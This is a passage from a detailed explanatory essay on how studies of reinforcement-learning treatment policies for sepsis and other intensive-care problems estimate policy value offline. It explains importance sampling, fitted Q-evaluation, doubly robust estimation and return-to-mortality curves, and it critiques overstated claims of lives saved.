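The usual formula for effective sample size, the equivalent number of equally weighted patients, comes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all patients have equal weight, $n_{\text{eff}}=n$, and if one patient has all the weight, $n_{\text{eff}}=1$. For the four patients above, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 8.5² / 43.69, or about 1.7.

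Long courses of treatment make this far worse. Many learned policies are deterministic, meaning they recommend a single action in each state. A single disagreement with the clinicians then makes the ratio for that step zero, which makes the patient's whole weight zero. If such a policy matches clinicians half the time at each of 18 steps, independently, the chance of matching at every step is 0.5¹⁸, or one in 262,144. Among 18,000 patients, about 0.07 would match on average. With 80% agreement at each step, about 320 would match, and with 90%, about 2,700.

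In real sepsis records, Gottesman and colleagues found that an average of 25 of 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight under their learned policy. They call this count the effective sample size; Kish's formula can only give the same number or a lower one. These patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 in the whole cohort, because each extra step is another chance for the clinicians and the policy to disagree. Even under a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action, only 167 patients had a non-zero weight, and they stayed for six steps on average. The problem therefore also affects policies that stay close to usual practice.

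The estimates were therefore unstable. Over 50 random splits of the data, the unweighted methods produced values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of ±100. The weighted methods gave more plausible values, but Gottesman and colleagues regard the huge variance of the unweighted ones as a warning about both. Dividing by the sum of the weights hides the extreme values, but the result still depends on the same few patients.

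Recent studies also have very small effective sample sizes. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, one learned policy had an effective sample size of 1.0 out of 500, and one patient held 99.98% of the weight. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* had far more data, but its effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, and its largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. It cites a rule of thumb that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the full sample.

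A common remedy is to soften the policy before evaluating it so that no patient's weight is zero, for example by giving the recommended action a probability of 0.99 and dividing the remaining 0.01 among the others. But with 25 actions, each of the others gets a probability of about 0.0004. If clinicians were equally likely to choose the recommended action or the one given instead, a patient whose treatment departs from the policy once would have about 1/2,400 of the weight of one whose treatment never does. Softening therefore raises the number of patients with non-zero weights much more than it raises Kish's effective sample size.

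Return estimates are more reliable when a policy stays close to current practice. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds policies from the treatments clinicians choose most often, and found that the variance of its estimates rose substantially as it increased the probability of switching treatment. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* reports effective sample size alongside estimated value and considers only candidate policies that no other candidate beats on both. Staying close to current practice is a sensible precaution, but it limits how much a policy can improve on what clinicians already do.

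### Why never treating can look best

Gottesman and colleagues also estimated the value of a policy that never gives fluids or vasopressors. Under one weighted estimation method, this policy seemed to outperform the clinicians, the learned policy and random treatment.

Only patients who received neither treatment at any step have non-zero weight under this policy, and most of them were at low risk to begin with. In principle, the weights correct for this. Suppose 50 patients are mildly ill and 50 are severely ill, and clinicians leave 80% of the mild group and 2% of the severe group untreated. On average, 40 mild patients and one severe patient go untreated. Their weights are 1/0.8, or 1.25, and 1/0.02, or 50, so each group has a total weight of 50, its original size. If 38 of the 40 mild patients survive and the severe one dies, the estimated survival rate without treatment is 47.5%.

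There is a 36% chance, however, that clinicians treated all 50 severe patients. In that case, the estimate uses only the mild patients and comes to 95%. This error occurs even though the database records severity and the clinicians' treatment probabilities are exactly right. It arises because the estimate is divided by the total weight of the patients who remain, so the mild group's average is taken as the average for everyone. If clinicians always treat severely ill patients, more data will not correct the error.

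A more informal check has a similar weakness. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) plotted death rates against the difference between the dose their policy recommended and the dose the clinician gave. Among moderately ill patients, the plot was U-shaped, with the lowest death rates where the two doses agreed, which they took as a sign that the policy might be valid. Gottesman and colleagues got the same shape for a random policy and for one that never treats. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so when the recommended dose is low, the patients whose clinicians gave a similar dose are more likely to survive. Most dose categories also represent such small amounts that, on the scale of the plot, almost any policy looks like one that never treats.

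### Simulating patients in a learned model

Another approach is to fit a model of how patients respond and run the policy inside it. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) starts from each test patient's first recorded state. The policy chooses an action, the model draws the next state, and the cycle repeats while the rewards add up. The study averages five such simulated courses, or *rollouts*, for each patient. The estimate is

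$$\hat J_{\text{model}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r(\hat s_{i,t},\hat a_{i,t})$$

where hats mark simulated states and actions and the fitted reward, and $H$ is the number of simulated steps.

Model-based estimates use data from every patient, so they vary much less than those from importance sampling. But the model must accurately predict the effects of treatments that clinicians rarely gave, and its errors compound because each predicted state is the starting point for the next. Jiang and Li note that the resulting bias is generally hard to quantify from the data. The bias can make estimates too high or too low. Gottesman and colleagues' implausibly high value of 70, mentioned earlier, came from such a model, whereas a model in a simulated sepsis task consistently gave values that were too low.

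The model also depends on how researchers summarise a patient. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patient measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated this four times with the same data and algorithm, changing only the random start for the clustering. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed a method that needs neither weights nor a simulated patient. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates the *Q-function*, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the return expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. It works in rounds:

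1. Start with an arbitrary guess, such as zero for every state and action.
2. For each recorded step, add the reward to the discounted value that the current guess gives the next state under the policy:

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s'_i)\,\hat Q_{k-1}(s'_i,a')$$

3. Fit a new function $\hat Q_k$ that predicts $y_i$ from the state and action at that step.
4. Repeat, then average the final function over patients' first states, using the actions the policy would choose there.

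In the standard sepsis task, the first round captures only which last steps led to survival. The second carries that information back one step, and it takes eighteen rounds to cover a full course.

FQE uses every recorded step. If a doctor departs from the policy at step seven, the other seventeen steps still count, whereas importance sampling with a fixed policy would discard the patient. An FQE estimate can therefore be stable even when the effective sample size is 1.0, and the sepsis study with that figure correctly notes that it differs from the size of the sample used to fit FQE. The low figure still matters because it means that hardly anyone in the records received the policy's treatment from start to finish, so FQE has to join one patient's first day to another's second. This works only if the recorded state contains everything relevant about the first day.

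The fitted function must also be flexible enough to represent the true returns, and there must be data for the actions the policy recommends. Without such data, FQE still produces an estimate. If the policy recommends no treatment for a very sick patient, FQE may extrapolate from less sick patients who did well without treatment, and there is no large weight to reveal the problem.

### Q-values from training

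Many algorithms learn a Q-function while looking for the best policy, so it is tempting to read the policy's value off that. The training target is almost the same as in FQE:

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q_{k-1}(s'_i,a')$$

Training differs from FQE only in using the highest value among the available actions, rather than the value of the action the policy would choose. Taking the maximum biases the result upwards. Suppose all 25 doses are equally good for a patient, with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 25 estimates will be about 20 on average. Training adds this overestimate to the target for the previous step, takes another maximum there, and repeats the process back to the start of the course. Rarely used doses have the largest errors, so they are especially likely to have the highest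 estimate.

A policy may choose a dose because chance errors in the training data made it look better than it is, which inflates the policy's estimated return. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids most of this bias if researchers run it on separate patients, whose data have different errors.

Raghu and colleagues found that Q-values were often too high, so they changed the algorithm to have one network pick the action and another supply its value. They also kept Q-values between −20 and 20; final rewards were ±15. Another remedy, *conservative Q-learning*, lowers the values of actions missing from the data. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* uses it for patients waking from anaesthesia. The method aims for a lower bound on the policy's value. This may make the policy safer, but the values are deliberately low, so they don't estimate its return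 either.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts from a fitted Q-function and corrects it with what happened to real patients. Jiang and Li define it from the last step backwards:

$$\hat V^{\text{DR}}_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\left(r_t+\gamma\hat V^{\text{DR}}_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

$\hat V(s_t)$ is the predicted return under the policy, and the part in brackets is how much better or worse the patient did than predicted for the treatment received. The value after the last step is zero, and the final estimate is the average of $\hat V^{\text{DR}}_1$ over patients.

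For example, suppose that at the last step the predicted chance of survival is 0.8 under the policy and 0.7 under the treatment the patient got, and the ratio is 1.6. A patient who survives contributes 0.8 + 1.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 1.28, and one who dies contributes 0.8 + 1.6 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.32. If 70% of such patients survive, as predicted, the corrections average zero and the estimate stays at 0.8. If only 60% survive, the corrections lower the estimate by 0.16, to 0.64.

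The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is correct if either the estimated probabilities of clinicians' treatment choices or the Q-function is correct. In hospital data, both usually come from the same recorded variables, so a missing variable can make both wrong.

For a deterministic policy, the correction is often zero. If the doctor departs from the policy at the first step, $\rho_1$ is zero and that patient contributes only the prediction $\hat V(s_1)$. If doctors agree with the policy half the time at that step, this happens for half the patients. When the only reward comes at the end, a patient's actual survival enters the correction only if the doctor followed the policy throughout. Raghu and colleagues report in an appendix that their estimate was higher for the learned policy than for clinicians, but that it often relied on the model alone and they could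 not easily provide statistical guarantees.

When Gottesman and colleagues used a weighted doubly robust estimator, their learned policy was the only one whose estimates mostly lay above the clinicians' value. However, all the policies had similar medians, and the researchers considered the results inconclusive. With a weighted estimator that used no model, the estimates varied more and the possible advantage disappeared. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the model's overestimates, which carry over into the doubly robust estimate. Doubly robust estimation is still in use. *DeepEN* applies it on top of a separate FQE model fitted for each policy.

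### Which estimators rank policies well

Researchers need the true returns to compare estimators, so in practice they use a simulator. In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shengpu Tang and Jenna Wiens used a simple sepsis simulator with four vital signs, a marker for diabetes and eight combinations of treatments. Survival earned +1 and death −1. They trained 96 policies with different settings, estimated each one's value from 10,000 simulated patients, and compared the estimated ranking with the true one. They repeated this ten times.

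| Estimator | Rank correlation with true value | Behaviour of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 | Closest to the true values |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | Spread over almost the whole range, even for good policies |
| Rollouts in a learned model | 0.66 | Nearly all close to 0 |
| Weighted doubly robust, with FQE | 0.64 | Sometimes picked a policy more than 0.5 below the best |
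| Q-values from training | Below 0.3 | Little relation to true value |

Doubly robust estimation did worse than either of the methods it combines. Tang and Wiens suggest several likely causes, including limited data and errors in the estimated clinician probabilities. The learned model put policies in a reasonable order but gave almost all of them the same wrong value, so a good ranking isn't enough for predicting death rates.

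FQE is slow because it fits a new series of functions for every policy. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using importance sampling to shortlist candidates and FQE to choose among them. Shortlisting 24 of 96 candidates did at least as well as running FQE on all of them, except with very small samples, such as 500 patients.

The test conditions were easy for every method. The simulated clinicians chose treatments at random, so the data covered every option well, and the state had no errors or gaps. When Tang and Wiens used data from near-optimal clinicians who rarely experimented, policy selection became slightly worse. Several standard estimators also did poorly in EpiCare, a simulator designed to resemble real care more closely. The ranking of methods is useful evidence, but a correlation of 0.89 is probably close to the best case.

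Since no single method is reliable, some studies report several and look for agreement. The stroke registry study required its doubly robust and FQE estimates of improvement to be within 0.02 of each other. Under its standard reward they differed by 0.055, more than five times the largest gain mentioned earlier, so they failed the check. Passing would be less informative, because two estimates based on the same incomplete description of patients can agree and both be wrong. Zhao calls agreement a diagnostic and says researchers must still examine the assumptions the estimators share.

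### The reward as an input

Every estimator takes the reward as given, so none can detect a bad one. If someone reversed the sign of every reward in the sepsis task, so that each death scored +100, importance sampling would give the same estimate with the opposite sign, the same effective sample size and an interval of the same width. With the early-warning reward that can score an early death above a long survival, even a perfect estimator would give a high return to a policy that hastened such deaths.

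The standard formulas also assume that the record contains every reward. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, found that about 72% of sepsis patients in their MIMIC-III data lacked a complete 48-hour course, mostly because they left intensive care early. They proved that leaving out the missing steps does not bias the estimate in large samples if the recorded history fully explains why data are missing. The estimate can be biased if the missingness also depends on the unseen outcome, as when doctors discharge patients who are recovering.

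More data don't reduce that bias. In a simulation where better outcomes made patients more likely to drop out, the standard estimate was too low by 0.60 with 500 patients and by 0.61 with 1,000. The share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value fell from 90% to 82%, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

Wang and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to the recorded steps that were most likely to go missing. To test the correction on real patients, they took 4,490 complete courses and deleted data by a known rule that depended partly on the patient's next level of consciousness. The deletion lowered the clinicians' estimated value from 1.08 to 0.50, and the correction raised it to 0.99. For one learned policy, the estimate fell from 2.16 to 1.44, and the correction raised it to 2.23. Without the correction, the learned policy's advantage over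 clinicians fell from 1.09 to 0.93, a smaller change than in either value. On the original records, the correction moved the estimates only slightly, but the true pattern of missing data there is unknown.

Sometimes the patient's next state is recorded but the reward is not. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) gives the example of quality-of-life questionnaires, which patients may skip when they feel worse even though the hospital still records their laboratory results. The method uses the steps with a recorded reward to learn how the next state reflects the reward, fills in the missing rewards, and then runs a version of FQE. It assumes that, given the current state, treatment and reward, whether the reward was recorded is unrelated to the next state.

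They tested it on 13,943 MIMIC-III sepsis patients by deleting between 20% and 80% of the rewards. Their estimates stayed close to those from the full data, while the other methods became more biased as more rewards went missing. An importance-sampling method failed entirely for lack of overlap. The test was easier than the questionnaire problem because the deleted rewards could be calculated from the recorded state. Each reward was the fall in a patient's SOFA score from one step to the next, and the state includes that score. A patient's quality of life is much harder to infer from laboratory results.

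## How do studies turn estimated returns into claims about lives saved?

An estimated return means little to a doctor, so many studies convert it into deaths avoided. Some use a curve, fitted to past patients, that relates return to death rate. Others argue that a policy works on the grounds that patients died less often when their doctors happened to treat them as it advises. The best-known study in the field includes early versions of both arguments.

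### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski and colleagues developed the AI Clinician, a sepsis system, by building 500 models from different random selections of MIMIC-III admissions. Each model had its own clustering of patient states, and they learned a policy from each. They softened each policy so that it chose its recommended dose 99% of the time, then estimated its value on the remaining admissions with weighted importance sampling. They resampled patients to put a 95% lower bound on each value and kept the policy with the highest bound. On a second database, that policy's estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for clinicians.

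Two plots support the estimated returns. The first groups clinicians' treatments into 100 bins by estimated return and shows that patients in the high-return bins died less often. The other shows that patients in the second database died least often when their doses were close to the recommended ones. The researchers reported the policy's value as a return and did not convert it to a death rate, but they pointed out that even a small percentage cut in sepsis mortality would save tens of thousands of lives a year worldwide.

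Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, began their critique with a figure from the study. In most of the 500 models, a policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. They attributed this to importance sampling. When doctors treat a very sick patient well and the patient still dies, the death lowers the clinicians' estimated value, but it has almost no weight in the learned policy's value if that policy would have chosen differently.

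They added that the algorithm could learn to exploit this by disagreeing with clinicians in hard cases. That isn't quite right, because the algorithm learned each policy from a table of transition probabilities, without importance sampling. But Komorowski and colleagues used importance sampling to choose among the 500 policies, and that step could favour a policy that disagrees with clinicians in hard cases.

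Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the method on 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both drugs, using one-hour steps. About 40% of these patients died. The clinicians' policy had a value between 15 and 20, and the best learned policy had a value of 40. They translated the learned policy's value into a death rate of about 30%. Yet for one patient whose blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour stretch, the learned policy recommended no treatment.

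Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that results from a different model, run on a fraction of their patients, are weak evidence about theirs, and that one patient's case proves nothing. Both points are fair. They agreed that weighted importance sampling, when applied to the never-treat policy, discards everyone who received a drug and so evaluates only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician couldn't have benefited from this bias, since it recommends more vasopressors than clinicians give. But a policy that recommends treatment can also benefit if it agrees with clinicians more often about patients who were likely to survive anyway.

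In their reply, the researchers also answered a complaint that the original article gave no evidence of the model's fit. They had simulated 2.5 million patient courses under the clinicians' policy, and 22.47% of the simulated patients died, compared with 22.5% of the real ones. This is good evidence that the model reproduces what happened under clinicians, but it is no evidence about the learned policy. The method that later studies use to predict deaths has the same problem.

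### Reading a death rate off a curve

Raghu and colleagues set out that method in their 2017 study of continuous patient states. It uses a return–mortality curve, which plots observed death rates against estimated returns:

1. For each recorded step of care, estimate the return expected after the clinician's action if clinicians carry on treating the patient. Raghu and colleagues used SARSA, which resembles fitted Q-evaluation but takes the clinician's actual next action in place of the one a new policy would choose.
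2. Sort the steps into bins by estimated return, and calculate what share of the steps in each bin belong to patients who died in hospital.
3. Join the bins into a curve.
4. Estimate the new policy's average return by off-policy evaluation, and read off the death rate at that point on the curve.

On the study's scale of ±15, the clinicians' average return was 9.87. The curve converts this to a death rate of 13.9%, close to the 13.7% of test patients who died. The study's better policy had an estimated return of 10.73, which converts to 11.2%. This is 2.7 percentage points below the clinicians' rate, but the abstract reports a reduction of "up to 3.6%", which matches the gap between the top of the clinicians' error range (14.4%) and the bottom of the policy's (10.8%).

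The curve here does little more than convert points of return into a mortality rate. Survival is worth 30 points more than death on this scale, so without discounting, a gain of 0.86 in return equals 2.9 fewer deaths per hundred patients. An overestimate of less than one point would therefore be enough to produce the whole estimated reduction in deaths.

The curve is still in use. *DeepEN* applies it to tube feeding, using data from 11,378 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV. Its policy sets calories, protein and water every four hours. The table compares that policy with clinicians, a model trained to imitate them, a policy based on American nutrition guidelines, and random doses.

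| Policy | Estimated return | Death rate read off the curve |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEN | 9.48 | 18.8% |
| Imitation of clinicians | 8.17 | 22.6% |
| Clinicians | 8.11 | 22.8% |
| Guideline | 7.52 | 25.2% |
| Random | 5.73 | 28.7% |

In the test set, 22.5% of patients died, which is again close to the clinicians' figure. *DeepEN* describes its result as about 40 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. By the same reasoning, following the guideline would cause 24 more deaths per 1,000 than current practice. *DeepEN* notes that randomised trials of aggressive and conservative feeding have had mixed results. That would be a little surprising if feeding decisions could change the death rate by ten percentage points.

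*DeepEN*'s reward also complicates the conversion. It gives +15 for survival, −15 for death, and smaller amounts for keeping glucose, phosphate and sodium near the middle of their normal ranges. Patients with stable blood chemistry therefore have higher returns, and they die less often, partly because they are less ill. If a policy improves blood chemistry without preventing deaths, its return still rises, and the curve converts that rise into lives saved.

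A sensitivity analysis in *DeepEN* suggests that the estimated death rate depends on the choice of rewards. With a reward for survival alone, the estimate was 22.1%, 0.7 percentage points below the clinicians' rate. Adding rewards for blood chemistry lowered it to 18.8%, four points below the clinicians' rate, but this was the lowest of six estimates obtained with different weights for those rewards. The extra rewards may have helped the algorithm learn, as the researchers intended. But they also raise the return when blood chemistry improves, and the curve relating returns to death rates could convert that increase into a lower estimate even if no more patients survived.

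*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of curve on 21,595 patients from many US hospitals. The curve gave estimated death rates of 14.3% for clinicians and 12.1% for the learned policy. But 18.2% of these patients died, so the estimate for clinicians was 3.9 points too low, an error larger than the claimed improvement of 2.2 points. The results table labels every policy's figure "observed mortality", although nobody had treated a patient by the learned policy. Its 95% interval for that policy, 12.07% to 12.13%, is far too narrow to reflect an error of 3.9 points.

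### Why a calibrated curve isn't enough

Matching the clinicians' observed death rate is a weak test of a curve. Raghu and colleagues and *DeepEN* both built their curves from the test patients and then checked them against the clinicians' death rate in the same patients. If a curve built this way is nearly straight, its death rate at the average return will be close to the overall death rate, even if the treatments had no effect.

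Suppose 1,000 patients receive one of two treatments, A or B, and neither has any effect. Half are mildly ill, and 5% of them die, while the other half are severely ill, and 35% die. Doctors can see who is severely ill, but the database doesn't record severity. They give A to 80% of the mild patients and 20% of the severe ones.

| | Given A | Deaths | Given B | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 20 | 100 | 5 |
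| Severe | 100 | 35 | 400 | 140 |
| Total | 500 | 55 | 500 | 145 |

In this example, the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The estimated return is 0.89 after A and 0.71 after B, and the observed death rates are 11% and 29%, so the curve relating return to mortality fits perfectly. It also gives the correct death rate under clinicians, which is 20% at their average return of 0.80.

Suppose a study evaluates the policy "always A" with no record of severity. Importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation would both estimate its return at 0.89, which the curve converts to a death rate of 11%. The study would report nine lives saved per hundred patients, but 20% would actually die, the same as under usual care. Because the reward is survival itself, there is no proxy gap, and the whole error is estimation gap. The curve can't reveal this error because it includes only patients whom clinicians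 treated in their usual way.

The curve also describes differences between individual patients, while a policy's value is an average over all of them. Patients with high returns were usually less ill to begin with. A new policy has to raise the same patients' returns by treating them differently, and the curve doesn't show that this would lower their risk to that of the healthier group.

Averaging patients' returns before reading a death rate off the curve causes a separate error if the curve bends. Suppose the curve gives death rates of 5% at a return of 12, 10% at 8 and 45% at 4. If half the patients have a return of 12 and half have a return of 4, 25% of them die, but the curve gives 10% at their average return of 8. Such a bend might explain why Liu and colleagues' figure for clinicians was too low.

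*DeepEN* built the curve from each patient's average estimated return across the whole stay, then used it to convert doubly robust estimates of the return from the start of the stay. These are different quantities, and their values could differ for reasons unrelated to treatment, such as the length of the stay.

### Patients treated as the policy advises

The other common argument compares past patients by how closely their treatment matched the policy. Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023) give a simple version in *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*. They trained a policy for giving steroids to sepsis patients in Amsterdam. When the doctors' choice matched the policy's, 22.38% of patient-days belonged to patients who later died in intensive care, compared with 28.33% when it did not.

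This needn't mean that following the policy saves lives. In the invented example above, 11% of patients whose treatment matched the "always A" policy die, compared with 29% of the rest, even though the treatment has no effect. Bologheanu and colleagues' policy withheld steroids on 62% of days, compared with 52% for doctors. The researchers note that doctors have tended to reserve steroids for sicker patients, and they expected this to bias the policy towards withholding them. Doctors' decisions would then match the policy more often for patients who were less ill.

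Their breakdown of the result also has a problem. When the policy withheld steroids, the death figures were 25.85% with agreement and 32.22% without. When it gave them, the figures were 33.02% and 34.27%. Both figures for agreement are higher than the overall 22.38%, so that number cannot be their average. If the breakdown is right, most of the difference is on days when the policy withheld steroids, where the bias should be strongest.

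Other studies plot deaths against the difference between the recommended and actual doses. Liu and colleagues write that an effective policy should produce a V-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero, and they found such a curve. But Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves from random policies and from policies that never treat. The plots can also contradict the return–mortality curve. Raghu and colleagues' better policy had the lowest estimated death rate, but in their plot for fluids, deaths fell as doctors' doses moved further from the doses it recommended.

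The AI Clinician's plot averages the differences between the doses patients received and the doses the policy advised, which hides some disagreements. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged in their 2019 reply that a patient who received a litre more fluid than advised and later a litre less would count as a perfect match. Adding up the absolute differences gave a different result. Jeter and colleagues raised the broader objection that a patient given more fluid than the policy advised may have been sicker from the start.

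Many researchers therefore adjust for severity in a regression, but this helps only as far as the recorded variables capture how ill the patients were. Suppose the database in the example includes a severity score that is right for 80% of patients in each group. Among patients with a low score, 6.8% of those given A die, compared with 20% of those given B. Among those with a high score, the rates are 20% and 33.2%. Adjustment reduces the apparent benefit of A from 18 percentage points to about 13, although the true benefit is zero.

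*DeepEN* adjusts for age, sex, weight and SOFA score, although its policy uses 102 variables. Each extra level of average distance from the policy's doses, on a four-level scale, was associated with about 2.9 times the odds of death. Distance from random doses had no clear association with death, which *DeepEN* interprets as evidence that its policy captures something relevant to outcomes. It may, but that something could be how ill the patients were. The same doubt applies to Tan and colleagues' agreement regressions for CN-PR.

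*DeepEN*'s other regressions make the argument harder to accept. Patients whose treatment was closer to the guideline were less likely to die, although the return–mortality curve ranks the guideline below clinicians. Patients whose treatment was closer to the model of typical clinician behaviour were more likely to die, although the curve gives that model almost the same death rate as clinicians. If these associations showed how well a policy works, they would imply that doctors could improve outcomes by departing from their usual care. A more likely explanation is that distance from a policy partly reflects which patients received unusual care. *DeepEN* acknowledges that the regressions can't establish causation.

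### Scoring a policy on its own reward

Some studies report only that the learned policy earned a higher return, without converting the difference into deaths. Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, report returns of 83.3 for their ventilation policy and 51.1 for clinicians. They illustrate the difference with two patients, aged 46 and 82, who both died. The clinicians' treatment scored −100 in each case, while the policy's scored +96 and +98. Unlike the clinicians' scores, which reflect what happened, the policy's can only be predictions, because nobody knows whether different ventilator settings would have saved either patient.

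Comparing returns across studies is also unsafe, even when the scales look alike. In a hospital where 20% of patients die, a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death gives an average return of 60 without discounting. Liu and colleagues made the penalty for death half the size of the reward for survival. With +100 and −50, the same hospital has an average return of 70, though just as many patients die. Rescaling can fix this example, but it can't help when only one reward includes oxygen levels or blood chemistry, because the two returns then measure different things.

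Using a single reward for both policies doesn't make the comparison fair if one of them was trained on it. Let $\pi_1$ be the best policy for reward 1 and $\pi_2$ the best policy for reward 2, and let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the true returns under each reward. By definition,

$$J_1(\pi_1)\ge J_1(\pi_2)\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi_2)\ge J_2(\pi_1)$$

Each policy scores at least as high as the other on its own reward, regardless of which is better for patients. Clinicians are at the same disadvantage because they weren't trying to maximise either reward. Liu and colleagues rewarded their policy for keeping oxygen saturation between 94% and 98%, then reported that it would do so 58.7% of the time, compared with 47.8% for clinicians. This difference may show that training worked, but it isn't independent evidence that patients would benefit.

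The circularity does less harm when the reward is survival, because a true gain in survival is worth having however the policy was trained. It is more serious with a learned reward, because any fault in the reward shapes the policy and then raises its score. The policy may therefore look best where the reward is wrong. A fairer comparison would score every policy on an outcome that none of them was trained on, although researchers would still have to estimate that outcome.

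### A more cautious design

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) avoids several of these problems. Loop diuretics make the body excrete excess fluid, and doctors disagree about when to start and stop them. The study covers 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan, with one decision a day about whether to give the drug. The reward is +100 if the patient leaves hospital alive and −100 if not.

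The policy departs from current practice much less than the AI Clinician does. It groups patients into 60 states and defers to clinicians in 36 of them, where giving or withholding the drug seemed to make little difference to the outcome. In another 22, it recommends what most clinicians already do. It goes against the majority only in the remaining two, where it always gives the drug and clinicians gave it about a third of the time. Without the deferral rule, no candidate policy reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data, the minimum the researchers required.

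The policy was learned from stays in 2015–2018 and tested on 6,805 stays in 2019. Survival earns +100 and death −100, without discounting, so mortality can be calculated directly from the average return, without a fitted curve. The clinicians' return of 87.56 gives a mortality of 6.2%, which matches the observed rate, and the policy's return of 88.59 gives 5.7%. The estimated reduction is 0.52 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 1.05, so it may be zero. The effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half the test set and far better than in most sepsis studies.

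Lee and colleagues emphasise a larger effect in their abstract. Among the 2,152 stays that included one of the two states where the policy goes against the majority, the estimated death rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. The effective sample size there was 550, so the 2.2% corresponds to only about 12 deaths. Doctors may also have withheld the drug from some of these patients for reasons missing from the database. Patients in these states were older than average and had mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues suggest might explain the doctors' hesitation.

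The study's design greatly reduces the problem of having too few comparable patients. Four methods estimated similar improvements, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounding could affect all four, because patients who received the drug may have differed from those who didn't in ways the data don't record.

### Estimates as hypotheses

Researchers usually present these estimates as a reason for further study, not for changing treatment. In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed prospective testing. Lee and colleagues call retrospective evaluation a preliminary step for finding policies worth a prospective study, and Liu and colleagues ask for randomised trials.

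This defence is reasonable, because researchers can't run a trial of every policy, and an estimate used to choose candidates doesn't have to be accurate enough to predict a death rate. The AI Clinician has since reached bedside tests, as its developers asked.

However, people who repeat the numbers often leave out the caveats. A trade article, *'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time. Hospital records can't establish that, because they contain only the outcomes of the decisions doctors made, not of the alternatives. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI advice, credits systems like the AI Clinician with "immense potential to reduce mortality", from around 13% to around 5%. New studies with doctors still report estimated values. For example, *Indirect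 Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports the estimated difference in value between its AI's recommendations and the original clinicians' treatment.

The defence is also stronger for random errors than for confounding. If the errors were random, the policies with the highest estimates would still tend to be better than the rest, and trials would identify the failures. Confounding consistently inflates the estimates for treatments that doctors gave to healthier patients. In the example above, "always A" would rank first among candidates for a trial, ahead of a treatment that modestly helped the severely ill.

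## Can a reward that predicts outcomes well still favour worse treatment?

A reward can predict survival well under every treatment and still give the highest return to the treatment that kills the most patients. This error is part of the proxy gap, and it could remain even if researchers knew exactly what return each policy would earn. Researchers usually defend a reward on this point by showing that it predicts outcomes, as Tan and colleagues did for CN-PR, but accurate prediction does not rule out the error.

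### Surrogate endpoints

Medical statisticians know this problem from trials that measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, in place of survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard for such measurements, which *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates, sets out. A valid test of whether a treatment has no effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it has no effect on the true outcome. The main condition is

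$$\lambda_T(t\mid S(t),Z)=\lambda_T(t\mid S(t))$$

where $\lambda_T$ is the rate of death at time $t$ among patients still alive, $S(t)$ is the surrogate and $Z$ is the treatment group. Among patients with the same surrogate value, in other words, the risk of death must not depend on the treatment. The surrogate must also predict death, and a treatment that changes the surrogate must change the average risk.

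A hypothetical drug shows what happens when the main condition fails. Under usual care, 60% of patients reach a good score on a health measure, and 5% of them die. The other 40% have a poor score, and 30% of them die. The drug raises the share with a good score to 80% but also adds eight percentage points to every patient's risk of death.

| Per 1,000 patients | Good score | Deaths | Poor score | Deaths | All deaths |
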